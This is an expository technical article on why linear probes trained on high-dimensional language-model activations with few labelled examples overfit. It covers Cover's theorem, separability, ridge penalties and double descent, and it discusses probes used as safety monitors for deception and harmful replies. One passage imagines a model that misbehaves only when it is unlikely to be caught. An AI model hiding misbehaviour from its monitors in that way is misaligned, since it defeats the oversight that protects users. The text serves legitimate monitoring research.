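# Overfitting in linear probes trained on high-dimensional activations with few labelled examples

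## What a linear probe is and how it comes to have more features than examples

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts a label, such as whether a statement is true or whether a reply could hurt someone. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image classifiers and warned that a probe with too many features could overfit until its measurements were meaningless. The risk is greater with large language models, because a single activation gives the probe thousands of features, while the person training it may have only a few dozen labelled examples.

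Researchers first used probes to find out what a network represents. If a linear probe can predict a property of the input from one layer's activations, that layer contains the information in an easily accessible form. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) makes this kind of argument about whether a task needs an external tool. If a flawed test inflates the probe's score, the researcher draws a false conclusion about the model. Overfitting can also lead to the opposite error, when the probe does badly on new examples and the researcher concludes that the layer lacks information it contains.

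Monitoring deployed models is a newer use. A probe on one layer adds almost no computation to running the model, so a company can score every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a slower check. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained such monitors to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that fail to follow the user's instruction. If tests overstate a monitor's accuracy, it will miss more cases or raise more false alarms than expected. For example, if a monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations in tests but 3% in deployment, reviewers get 20,000 more false alarms for every million harmless conversations.

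A probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model generates text, which can push the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a noisy or brittle direction makes steering unreliable, and a good test score does little to rule that out. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better, while the difference between the two classes' average activations steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy.

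### From a text to one vector

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common tokenizer, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model maps each token to a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector based on the earlier text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 activations, all of the same length.

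A probe usually needs one vector per text, so one has to choose a layer and a way to combine or select the token activations. The simplest option is to take the activation at the last token, since it can carry information from all the tokens before it. Gao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both do this. The main alternative is the mean over tokens. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also tried the maximum over tokens and a weighted mean. With a linear probe, averaging the vectors and scoring the result gives the same score as scoring each token and averaging the scores, but the second method also shows which tokens contributed most to the score.

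The choice of tokens to average matters. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception data from pairs of identical statements, one under a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and one under a prompt describing it as deceptive. They averaged only over the statement's tokens, because the system prompt contains the label in plain words. In their high-stakes data, they left out the fixed markers of the chat template, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the average because they are the same in both classes.

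After pooling, the probe's input is a vector with d coordinates, or features, whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand.

### The logistic probe

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each feature, collected in a vector w, and a single offset b. For an input x its score is

w·x + b

that is, multiply each feature by its weight, add up the products and add b. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score s into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 3 becomes about 0.95, and a score of −3 about 0.05. The inputs with a score of exactly 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary between the two predicted classes, and w points at right angles to it. This is why w can double as a steering direction.

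Training picks the w and b that minimise a loss over n labelled examples. With labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1, the loss is

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the average log loss. An example with a score of 0 contributes log 2, or about 0.69. An example 3 units from 0 contributes about 0.05 if it is on the correct side and about 3.05 if it is on the wrong side, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The second term is the ridge, or L2, penalty. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the log loss must improve to justify a longer weight vector. The penalty does not include the offset b.

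The penalty depends on the units of the features. A feature whose values are 100 times larger needs a weight 100 times smaller to have the same effect on the score, so its penalty is 10,000 times smaller. Gao and colleagues therefore standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples only.

The difference-of-means probe is an alternative to logistic regression. It sets w to the mean activation of the positive class minus the mean activation of the negative class, so there is no loss to minimise and no λ to choose.

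### λ and C

Software and papers state the strength of the ridge penalty on different scales, which causes a good deal of confusion. The Python library scikit-learn has traditionally asked for a number C, the inverse of the penalty strength, and applied it to the summed loss. In effect it minimises C times the sum of the log losses plus ½‖w‖². Dividing that expression by nC does not move its minimum, and it leaves the average log loss plus ‖w‖²/(2nC). Hence

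λ = 1/(nC)

The default in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* is C = 1, which means λ = 0.02 with 50 training examples and λ = 0.001 with 1,000. A user who keeps the default therefore still gets a regularised probe, but λ shrinks as the number of examples grows. According to scikit-learn's development documentation, C is deprecated from version 1.10 in favour of alpha, which equals 1/C, so λ = alpha/n.

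Papers also scale λ differently. The untuned baseline in *RAPTOR* uses λ = 1/n, which is equivalent to C = 1. Sun and colleagues write λ for 1/C, so with 900 training examples, their default of 10,000 is equivalent to a λ of about 11 when the loss is averaged. A λ copied from one paper into another's code may therefore need rescaling, depending on whether each loss is a sum or a mean.

### Splits, scores and overfitting

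A probe's score on the examples used to fit it is weak evidence of how it will perform on others, so practitioners divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit w and b on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the probe, such as those with different values of λ or from different layers, and report the score on the test set. That score is trustworthy only if no earlier choice depended on the test examples. Gao and colleagues use roughly 64% of their data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. At each layer, they try 100 values of λ, keep the one with the best validation accuracy, and refit the probe on the training and validation examples together before scoring it on the test set.

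Setting aside labelled examples for validation is easy with a few thousand labels but hard with a few dozen, since somebody with five positive examples can hardly spare one. For this reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim did not use a validation set in their main experiments, and fixed C = 1 for their linear probes in advance. The usual compromise is cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and repeating with a different part left out each time.

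The most common score for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With 3 positives and 4 negatives there are 12 possible pairs, and if the positive scores higher in 11 of them, the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if every score is doubled or has the same constant added. Accuracy requires a threshold, and Bajwa and Poesio preferred AUROC because no threshold is comparable across kinds of probe, or between familiar and unfamiliar data. They also thought that ranking is what matters in monitoring.

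AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, but a working monitor has to use a specific one. Tyagi and Heimersheim also report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is the share of positives a probe catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

A probe overfits when it fits accidental patterns in its training sample, so it scores worse on new examples from the same source than on the training examples. Distribution shift means that the examples a probe is used on differ in kind from those it was trained on. Bajwa and Poesio trained their high-stakes probe on single-turn prompts written by GPT-4o, then tested it on held-out prompts from the same collection and on real multi-turn conversations. A lower score on the held-out prompts than on the training prompts would suggest overfitting. If the probe did well on the held-out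 prompts but badly on the real conversations, the likely cause would be distribution shift, and more labelled prompts from the same collection might not help much.

### Thousands of features, far fewer labels

The number of features depends on the probe's input. Activations from one layer of a current open model give a few thousand features. Joining the vectors from all layers end to end multiplies that by the number of layers. The input can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a small subset of items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. The SAE that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Gemma-2-9b has 16,384 latents, of which about 408 are active at a time. For the Qwen3 models, they used transcoders, a related kind of network, with ten times as many latents.

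The table sets these sizes against 900 training examples, the number that Sun and colleagues had.

| Input to the probe | Features (d) | Features per example at n = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 2.3 |
| One layer of Llama-3.3-70B | 8,192 | 9.1 |
| SAE latents, one layer of Gemma-2-9b | 16,384 | 18 |
| All layers of Qwen3-1.7B joined | 59,392 | 66 |
| Transcoder latents, one layer of a Qwen3 model | 163,840 | 182 |
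| All layers of Llama-3.3-70B joined | 663,552 | 737 |

Nine hundred is a fairly large number of labels. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 examples. Bajwa and Poesio had 306 matched pairs for deception, before setting a fifth of them aside for testing, and about 1,500 examples per class for high-stakes situations. Even the larger dataset had only about 3,000 examples, fewer than the 4,096 features in one layer of the model they probed. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and 1,750 negatives. The total number of examples overstates how much data there is when nearly all of them belong to one class.

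Labels are scarce partly because the behaviour of interest is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim imagine a future where developers have thousands of records of a model behaving well and only a handful of it misbehaving. This could happen because training has removed most of the bad behaviour, or because the model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. In the second case, the few examples found are very important, and developers cannot simply collect more.

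Labelling also takes work, since the right label often depends on the model as well as the text. A false statement counts as dishonest only if the model had the correct answer available. To check this, the MASK benchmark first asks the model neutral questions, then repeats them with pressure to answer falsely. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who used MASK for honesty, kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly the first time. Sun and colleagues had to run each model on every task without tools before they could label which tasks needed one. For two of the three concepts in Checkervarty's evaluation data, two language-model judges had to agree with the intended label, and a person then checked 30–40% of the examples.

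The standard remedy for the shortage of labelled examples is to have a language model write them. According to Checkervarty, almost all training data for monitoring probes is now generated this way. This easily raises n, but it is less certain how much distinct information the examples add. Tyagi and Heimersheim read through the spam messages that GPT-4o-mini had generated for them and found that some were highly similar to one another.

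## Why a probe can fit any labels when features outnumber examples

With 4,096 features and 2,000 labelled examples, a linear probe can normally fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. This follows from linear algebra and has little to do with what the network has learned.

Stack the n activations as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns, and collect the scores that the probe should give them in a vector y. Leaving out the offset for now, the weights must satisfy Xw = y, which is n equations in d unknowns. If the rows are linearly independent, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every choice of y. The shortest solution is

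w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

If the activation vectors of the n training examples are linearly independent, a linear probe on d features can produce any vector of outputs y on those examples. Setting each entry of y to +1 or −1 to match the example's label therefore gives a probe that makes no training errors, whatever the labels are. The activation vectors can be independent only if n is at most d.

A linear probe can fit all four possible labellings of the two three-feature examples (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The weights (0, 1, −1) give them scores of +1 and −1, and reversing the signs of the weights swaps the labels. The weights (1/3, 0, 0) make both examples positive, and the weights (−1/3, 0, 0) make both negative.

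An offset works like an extra feature that always equals 1, so it raises the limit from d examples to d + 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean, so the n rows add up to zero and are linearly dependent. The offset also restores the degree of freedom this removes.

### Cover's counting theorem

A classifier needs only the right sign for each example, not an exact score, so perfect fits remain possible well beyond n = d. Thomas Cover's function counting theorem gives the exact extent to which this is possible. The theorem is usually cited from a 1965 paper, but *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) had already presented it and traced the argument back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

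There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples as positive or negative. For a probe without an offset, the number of these labellings that are linearly separable is

N(n, d) = 2 · Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

where (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n−1, and is zero when k exceeds n−1. The theorem requires the vectors to be in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. This is stricter than saying that X has full rank, since full rank needs only one independent set of the maximum size. Vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1.

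The proof adds one example at a time. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version. Start with a separable labelling of n points and add a new point. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two separable labellings of n + 1 points. If no separating hyperplane passes through it, the new point can have only one label, and the old labelling extends to one. The total is therefore N(n, d) plus the number of old labellings that a hyperplane through the new point can separate. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves the same counting problem in d − 1 dimensions. Hence

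N(n+1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d−1)

This rule builds Pascal's triangle. Starting from N(1, d) = 2, because a single point can have either label, it gives the sum above. In two dimensions the count is 2n, so a line through the origin can separate 6 of the 8 labellings of three points and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

The share of labellings that are separable is N(n, d) / 2ⁿ, which equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If n is no larger than d, there are at most d − 1 tosses, so the share is 100%. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so getting at most d − 1 heads means getting more tails than heads, which has a probability of one half. The table gives the shares for a probe without an offset when d = 4,096, the size of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

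| Training examples (n) | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.4% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | less than 1 in 10⁷² |

The change is abrupt because the number of heads in many coin tosses is rarely far from its average. With 10,000 examples, the 9,999 tosses give about 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so 4,095 or fewer heads is at least 18 standard deviations below average. If someone adds randomly labelled examples one by one until no hyperplane separates them, the number that fit is 2d on average, here 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 91. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per weight.

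### What a perfect training score is worth

When n is at most d and the activations are linearly independent, a probe can reach 100% training accuracy on any labels, including random ones. That score therefore doesn't show whether the activations are related to the labels. For a probe with 4,096 features, a perfect score is still almost uninformative up to about 8,000 examples. A perfect fit to 10,000 balanced labels would be evidence of a relationship, because a probe of this size could almost never fit that many random labels. Even then, the probe might be using something that merely correlates with the intended concept.

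In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), most probes that fit their training examples well did poorly on test examples. The paper trained 1,272 probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the top ten. Of the 591 probes that reached at least 95% on their training examples, 426 scored below 10% on test examples and the other 165 scored 50% or more. Testing on held-out examples exposes this kind of memorisation. In *To See or To Please* (2026), for example, probes trained on random labels scored at chance in cross-validation.

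Cover also asked how far the training labels determine the label of a new example. He called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training examples label it positive and others label it negative. With fewer than d examples, every new activation that is linearly independent of the training activations is ambiguous, because it adds another independent row to X, so its score can take any value. For a random separable labelling, the probability that a new point is ambiguous stays close to 1 up to n = 2d. For large n and d, it then falls as 1/(n/d − 1), so it is still about 69% at n = 10,000 with d = 4,096 and drops below one half only beyond n = 3d.

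Learning theory measures this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that, in some arrangement, a type of classifier can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is d without an offset and d + 1 with one. Standard bounds use the VC dimension to limit the gap between training error and test error, but they give no useful guarantee unless n is far larger than the VC dimension. With 4,096 features, one common form of the bound needs about 3.5 million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a gap of at most 10 percentage points.

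Cover's percentages treat all labellings as equally probable, which real ones are not, as the pattern-recognition blog 37steps points out in *curse of dimensionality*. The post makes the same objection to VC bounds, but they don't assume this. They cover the worst case, so they too can be far more pessimistic than real data warrants. Cover himself noted that real categories form clusters and that training methods tend to put the boundary midway between them, both of which his analysis of new examples ignored. So although his theorem shows that a perfect fit proves nothing, a perfectly fitted probe may still predict well.

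### Logistic regression on separable data

A logistic probe minimises the log loss instead of solving Xw = y, and on separable data the log loss has no minimum. Suppose w and b classify every training example correctly. Multiplying both by 10 keeps the boundary in place but makes every score ten times larger. For an example with a score of 1 on the correct side, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. Scaling them up further lowers the loss again, so it approaches zero as the weights grow without bound.

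Statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist in this case. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) explains that this means at least one component of the estimate is infinite. Software still returns a finite answer because it stops at an iteration limit or when the improvements become tiny, so the length of the weight vector depends on the stopping rule. A ridge penalty of any strength keeps the estimate finite, provided that the training set contains both classes, because lengthening the weights eventually increases the penalty by more than it reduces the log loss.

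Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when to expect a finite answer without a penalty. The estimate exists only if the classes overlap, meaning that every possible hyperplane puts at least one example on the wrong side. Even a hyperplane that makes no errors but has some examples lying exactly on it is enough to rule out a finite estimate. The two researchers assumed that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that a logistic model generates the labels, then let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio d/n. They found a sharp boundary. If d/n is above it, the estimate almost certainly does not exist, and if d/n is below it, the estimate almost certainly does. With equally common classes, the boundary is

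h(γ) = the minimum over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²]

Here γ is the standard deviation of the true log-odds, so it measures how strongly the features determine the label. Z and X are standard normal variables, and V is X multiplied by a label that equals +1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise. The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. If γ = 0, then tV − Z is symmetric around zero, so the expectation is (t² + 1)/2. Its minimum is 1/2, which is Cover's result.

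A real relationship between features and labels makes separation easier. At γ = 2, where even the ideal classifier would be right only 78% of the time, the formula puts the boundary at a d/n of about 0.345. A probe with 4,096 features would then need about 11,900 examples before its unpenalised weights became finite, compared with 8,192 for balanced random labels. Unequal classes also make separation easier. If the labels are random but 90% are positive, the boundary is 0.255, and the same probe would need about 16,000 examples. In Candès and Sur's simulations of this case with 4,000 examples, the estimate existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28.

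Large differences in variance and strong correlations between features don't move the boundary, because any invertible linear transformation of the activations preserves linear separability. Only an exact linear dependence between features makes a difference. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extended the transition to elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian and some heavier-tailed distributions, and to other models for binary outcomes.

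Real activations are often separable too. Gao and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, another type of linear classifier, on six datasets at each of 28 layers. They reached zero training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations. The number of layers with zero errors ranged from 22 on the CounterFact dataset to all 28 on Sarcasm. Some runs stopped before they converged, so a few of the other 16 combinations may also be separable. Linear programming gives a more definite answer, and Candès and Sur used it in their simulations to check whether any weights classify every example correctly.

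### Which separating hyperplane training finds

If one hyperplane separates the examples, infinitely many do, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that some of them generalise well and others do not. The training method has to settle on one. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss moves towards the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction whose hyperplane lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. For a probe without an offset, one obtains it by solving

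minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

The weights after t steps are ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, if at all, where ŵ is the solution.

This happens because each example's loss gradient moves the weights towards classifying that example more confidently, but once the example is well on the correct side of the boundary, its gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. An example with a score of 5 moves the weights about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. Late in training, almost all of the movement therefore comes from the few examples closest to the boundary, which are the ones that define the maximum margin.

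The probe's direction converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. After t steps, the training loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the distance between the two directions has fallen only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A probe trained for a few hundred steps may therefore have almost no training loss and still be some way from the maximum-margin direction.

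The theorem covers plain gradient descent with a small enough step size. In an example from Soudry and colleagues, the optimiser Adam also reached zero training errors but settled on a different direction. Treating the offset b as a constant feature changes the result slightly, because the quantity being minimised then includes b². Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that as λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of a penalised probe's solution approaches the maximum-margin direction. This holds for any solver that finds the minimum, including those in standard software that do not use plain gradient descent. With a larger λ, the solution is generally not the maximum-margin one.

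### Why the probabilities become overconfident

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the direction of the weights converges but their scale does not. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and AUROC depend only on the direction and the offset, if there is one. Probabilities also depend on the scale. Suppose a held-out positive example has a score of −0.5, so the probe gives it a 38% probability of being positive. This is a mild mistake, with a log loss of 0.97. If further training multiplies the weights by 20, the score becomes −10. The probe makes the same classification error, but the probability drops to 0.005% and the loss rises to 10.

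Once a probe classifies every training example correctly, making its predictions more confident always lowers the training loss, because there are no misclassified examples whose loss would rise. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss must eventually grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. They observed the same pattern in an image classifier that was a full neural network rather than a probe. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the length of its last layer's weights doubled.

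They concluded that a rising validation loss is a poor reason to stop training and recommended watching the validation error instead. This is good advice for a probe that only ranks or classifies examples, but it is risky for a monitor that acts on a stated probability, such as one that alerts a reviewer at 90%, because almost every score from an unpenalised probe could end up near 0% or 100%. Choosing the threshold from held-out scores avoids relying on the probabilities.

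### Where real activations depart from general position

The simplest exception occurs when two examples have identical activations but opposite labels. No probe can classify both correctly, however many features it has. This can happen with duplicate texts, or with different texts at the model's embedding layer, where a vector depends only on its own token. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses each sentence's activation at the last token, generally a punctuation mark. In a model whose embedding layer adds no positional information, all sentences ending in a full stop would have the same vector at that layer, though not in later layers.

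Templates produce a less obvious kind of linear dependence. Suppose a researcher writes 500 statements by inserting 50 city names into 10 sentence templates, and each activation is exactly the sum of a template vector and a city vector. The 500 activations then span at most 59 dimensions, even if the layer has 4,096 features. For any two templates A and B, the activations for A-Paris and B-Rome add up to the same vector as those for A-Rome and B-Paris. The two pairs must therefore have equal total scores, so no linear probe can make the first pair positive and the second pair negative. A linear probe could fit hardly any random labellings of 500 examples in 59 dimensions.

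If the activations lie exactly in a subspace of r dimensions, r replaces d in these results, and vectors that are not in general position within the subspace allow fewer separable labellings than Cover's formula gives. Real activations seldom satisfy such relations exactly. A network's layers are nonlinear, so combining a template and a city usually adds a small extra component, which in principle is enough to make the vectors independent again. Activations can therefore have a low effective dimension, with nearly all their variation in a few directions, and still be separable under any labelling. To fit arbitrary labels, a probe would then need very large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary, and a ridge penalty heavily penalizes such weights.

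## What decides how well a perfectly fitted probe predicts new examples

A probe that classifies every training example correctly can have an accuracy on new examples anywhere from near chance to close to the best possible. This accuracy depends mostly on how far the label shifts the activations, compared with the random variation that the probe picks up from its training sample. Both effects have short formulas in a simple model with two Gaussian classes.

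### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose positive and negative examples are equally common, and that a positive example's activation is a fixed vector μ plus noise, while a negative example's is −μ plus noise. The noise in each of the d coordinates is an independent standard normal variable. The length ‖μ‖ is the strength of the label signal. Someone who knew μ could use it as the probe's weights and would classify a new example correctly with probability Φ(‖μ‖), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. No classifier can do better. For ‖μ‖ = 2, this probability is 97.7%, however large d is.

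Anyone training a probe has to estimate μ from n examples, and the difference-of-means probe does so in the most direct way. Halving the difference, which changes no predictions, gives

w = μ + e

where e is the estimation error. Each class mean averages the noise of n/2 examples, which leaves a variance of 2/n in each coordinate, and half the difference between two such means has a variance of 1/n. The error in any one coordinate is tiny, but there are d coordinates, so the squared length of e is about d/n. With 50,000 features and 2,000 examples that is 25, while ‖μ‖² is only 4. Most of the probe's direction is then noise.

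A new positive example x = μ + z gets the score w·μ + w·z. The first part is about ‖μ‖², because e points in a random direction and is therefore almost perpendicular to μ. The second part has mean zero and variance ‖w‖², or about ‖μ‖² + d/n. The probe is right if the total is positive, and negative examples mirror positive ones, so

test accuracy ≈ Φ(‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + d/n))

A training example has an advantage, because its own noise went into w. It contributed 1/n of its noise vector to e, and multiplying that contribution by the noise itself gives ‖z‖²/n, or about d/n, always in favour of the correct label. The numerator therefore becomes ‖μ‖² + d/n, and

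training accuracy ≈ Φ(√(‖μ‖² + d/n))

A larger d/n raises training accuracy and lowers test accuracy. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and n = 2,000, a probe on 5,000 features reaches about 99.5% accuracy in training and 94% on new examples. With 50,000 features, it reaches nearly 100% in training but only about 77% on new examples. If the labels were random, so that μ = 0, the probe on 5,000 features would still get 94% of its training examples right, but only half of the new ones.

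*Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) proved a general version of the test formula for any number of classes, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. (The paper's shortened version for two opposite means is correct only if ‖μ‖ = 1.) It also proved that averaging is the best possible method when the classes are balanced and the means could point in any direction. The 77% therefore arises because two thousand examples don't contain enough information to locate μ in 50,000 dimensions, not because of a flaw in the difference-of-means probe. Only extra knowledge about where μ lies could help.

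Test accuracy rises steeply with the signal strength ‖μ‖. At d/n = 25, it is 58% for ‖μ‖ = 1, 77% for ‖μ‖ = 2 and 99.4% for ‖μ‖ = 4. When d/n is much larger than ‖μ‖², the quantity inside Φ is close to ‖μ‖²/√(d/n), so doubling the signal helps about as much as collecting 16 times as many examples.

Extra features lower test accuracy here only because they add noise and no signal. If the label instead shifted every feature by the same small amount, going from 5,000 to 50,000 features would raise ‖μ‖² from 4 to 40 and test accuracy from 94% to nearly 100%.

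Two adjustments bring the example closer to monitoring. If the classes are unequal, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, 4/(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) replaces n. One of Tyagi and Heimersheim's training sets, with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, is then equivalent to about 40 balanced examples. Multiplying the quantity inside Φ by √2 gives the AUROC instead of the accuracy, so the 77% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85.

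### The cost of a perfect fit near n = d

The difference-of-means probe is not optimised to fit its training labels, and with 5,000 features it misclassifies about 11 of the 2,000 training examples. Least squares, which minimises the squared difference between scores and labels, fits every label exactly once the number of features d exceeds the number of training examples n. Many weight vectors then do this, and the usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that gives each training example a score equal to its label, +1 or −1.

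In the two-class example, least squares multiplies the quantity inside Φ by √(1 − d/n) when d is below n, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed. When d is above n, a similar calculation for the minimum-norm solution gives a factor of √(1 − n/d). The table shows the results for ‖μ‖ = 2 and n = 2,000.

| Features (d) | Difference of means, training | Difference of means, new examples | Least squares, new examples |
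|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| 1,900 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 65.6% |
| 2,100 | 98.8% | 96.2% | 65.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 94.2% | 88.8% |
| 50,000 | nearly 100% | 77.1% | 76.7% |

Near d = n, least squares scores 30 percentage points lower than a simpler probe trained on the same data. With 50,000 features, the two are almost equal. The least-squares results also matter for logistic regression. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) proved in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* that when d is large enough compared with n, the maximum-margin probe is the same as the minimum-norm least-squares probe, because every training example lies exactly on the margin. Gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss moves towards that probe.

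### Double descent

As the number of features increases, the test error of the least-squares probe rises to a peak near d = n and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern to about three decades before its rediscovery in modern machine learning and reproduces it with a linear model.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the curve for regression. In their simplest case, the features are independent with unit variance, and the quantity to predict is y = x·β + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². The expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit, not counting the noise in the new example itself, approaches

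σ² · (d/n) / (1 − d/n)  if d < n

‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + σ² / (d/n − 1)  if d > n

When ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, always predicting zero gives an error of 5. The fitted model's error is 1 at d/n = 0.5 and 9 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as d/n approaches 1. When d/n is above 1, the error falls from 10.5 at d/n = 1.1 to a minimum for this range of about 3.5 at 1.8, then rises slowly towards 5.

The terms with σ² come from fitting the noise in the labels. When d is close to n, the training examples barely vary in at least one direction. For independent features with unit variance, the smallest non-zero sample variance in any direction is about (1 − √(d/n))², which is 0.086 at d/n = 0.5 but only 0.0006 at 0.95. To fit the label noise along such a direction, the probe must use a very large weight. New examples vary by a normal amount in that direction, so the large weight causes large errors.

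Once d is well above n, many weight vectors fit the labels, including some with small weights. In the example with ‖β‖² = 5, the squared length of the fitted weights falls from 14.5 at d/n = 1.1 to 0.6 at d/n = 10. The remaining problem is the term ‖β‖²(1 − n/d). The minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the n training activations, so it lies in an n-dimensional subspace, which contains on average only a fraction n/d of β's squared length. When d is far above n, noise therefore adds little error, but the fit misses most of the signal.

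The two-class example has a peak even though all its labels are correct. This is because no linear function of the activations gives exactly +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, and the discrepancy acts as noise in the least-squares fit.

More data can make an unpenalised least-squares probe worse. With 2,000 features and ‖μ‖ = 2, going from 1,000 to 1,900 training examples lowers its test accuracy from 88% to 65%. This happens because n has come close to d, though a researcher who saw the drop might suspect bad labels in the added examples.

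For an unpenalised logistic probe, the change of regime comes at the ratio where the classes become separable as d/n rises. According to Candès and Sur's formula, this ratio is 0.5 or less for Gaussian features and a logistic model. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) extends the analysis to logistic and maximum-margin classifiers, both for data from that model and for data from two Gaussian classes.

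Most people never see the peak in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that one should no longer expect it with early stopping and similar forms of regularisation. The difference-of-means column has no peak either, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that averaging classifies exactly like least squares with an infinitely strong ridge penalty.

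### When overfitting is benign

A probe that fits its training data perfectly also fits any wrong labels. If 10% of the training labels in the two-class example are flipped, with 5,000 features, the difference-of-means probe's accuracy on correctly labelled new examples falls from 94.2% to 92.3%. The minimum-norm probe, which fits all 200 wrong labels, falls from 88.8% to 78.1%. With 50,000 features, the minimum-norm probe falls only from 76.7% to 71.4%. The additional features make the wrong labels less harmful, but they also make the signal much harder to find, which lowers accuracy even when all the labels are correct.

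*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long et al., 2019) shows when a model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. This depends on the eigenvalues s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. Such benign overfitting needs a few high-variance directions that carry the signal, plus a very large number of low-variance ones.

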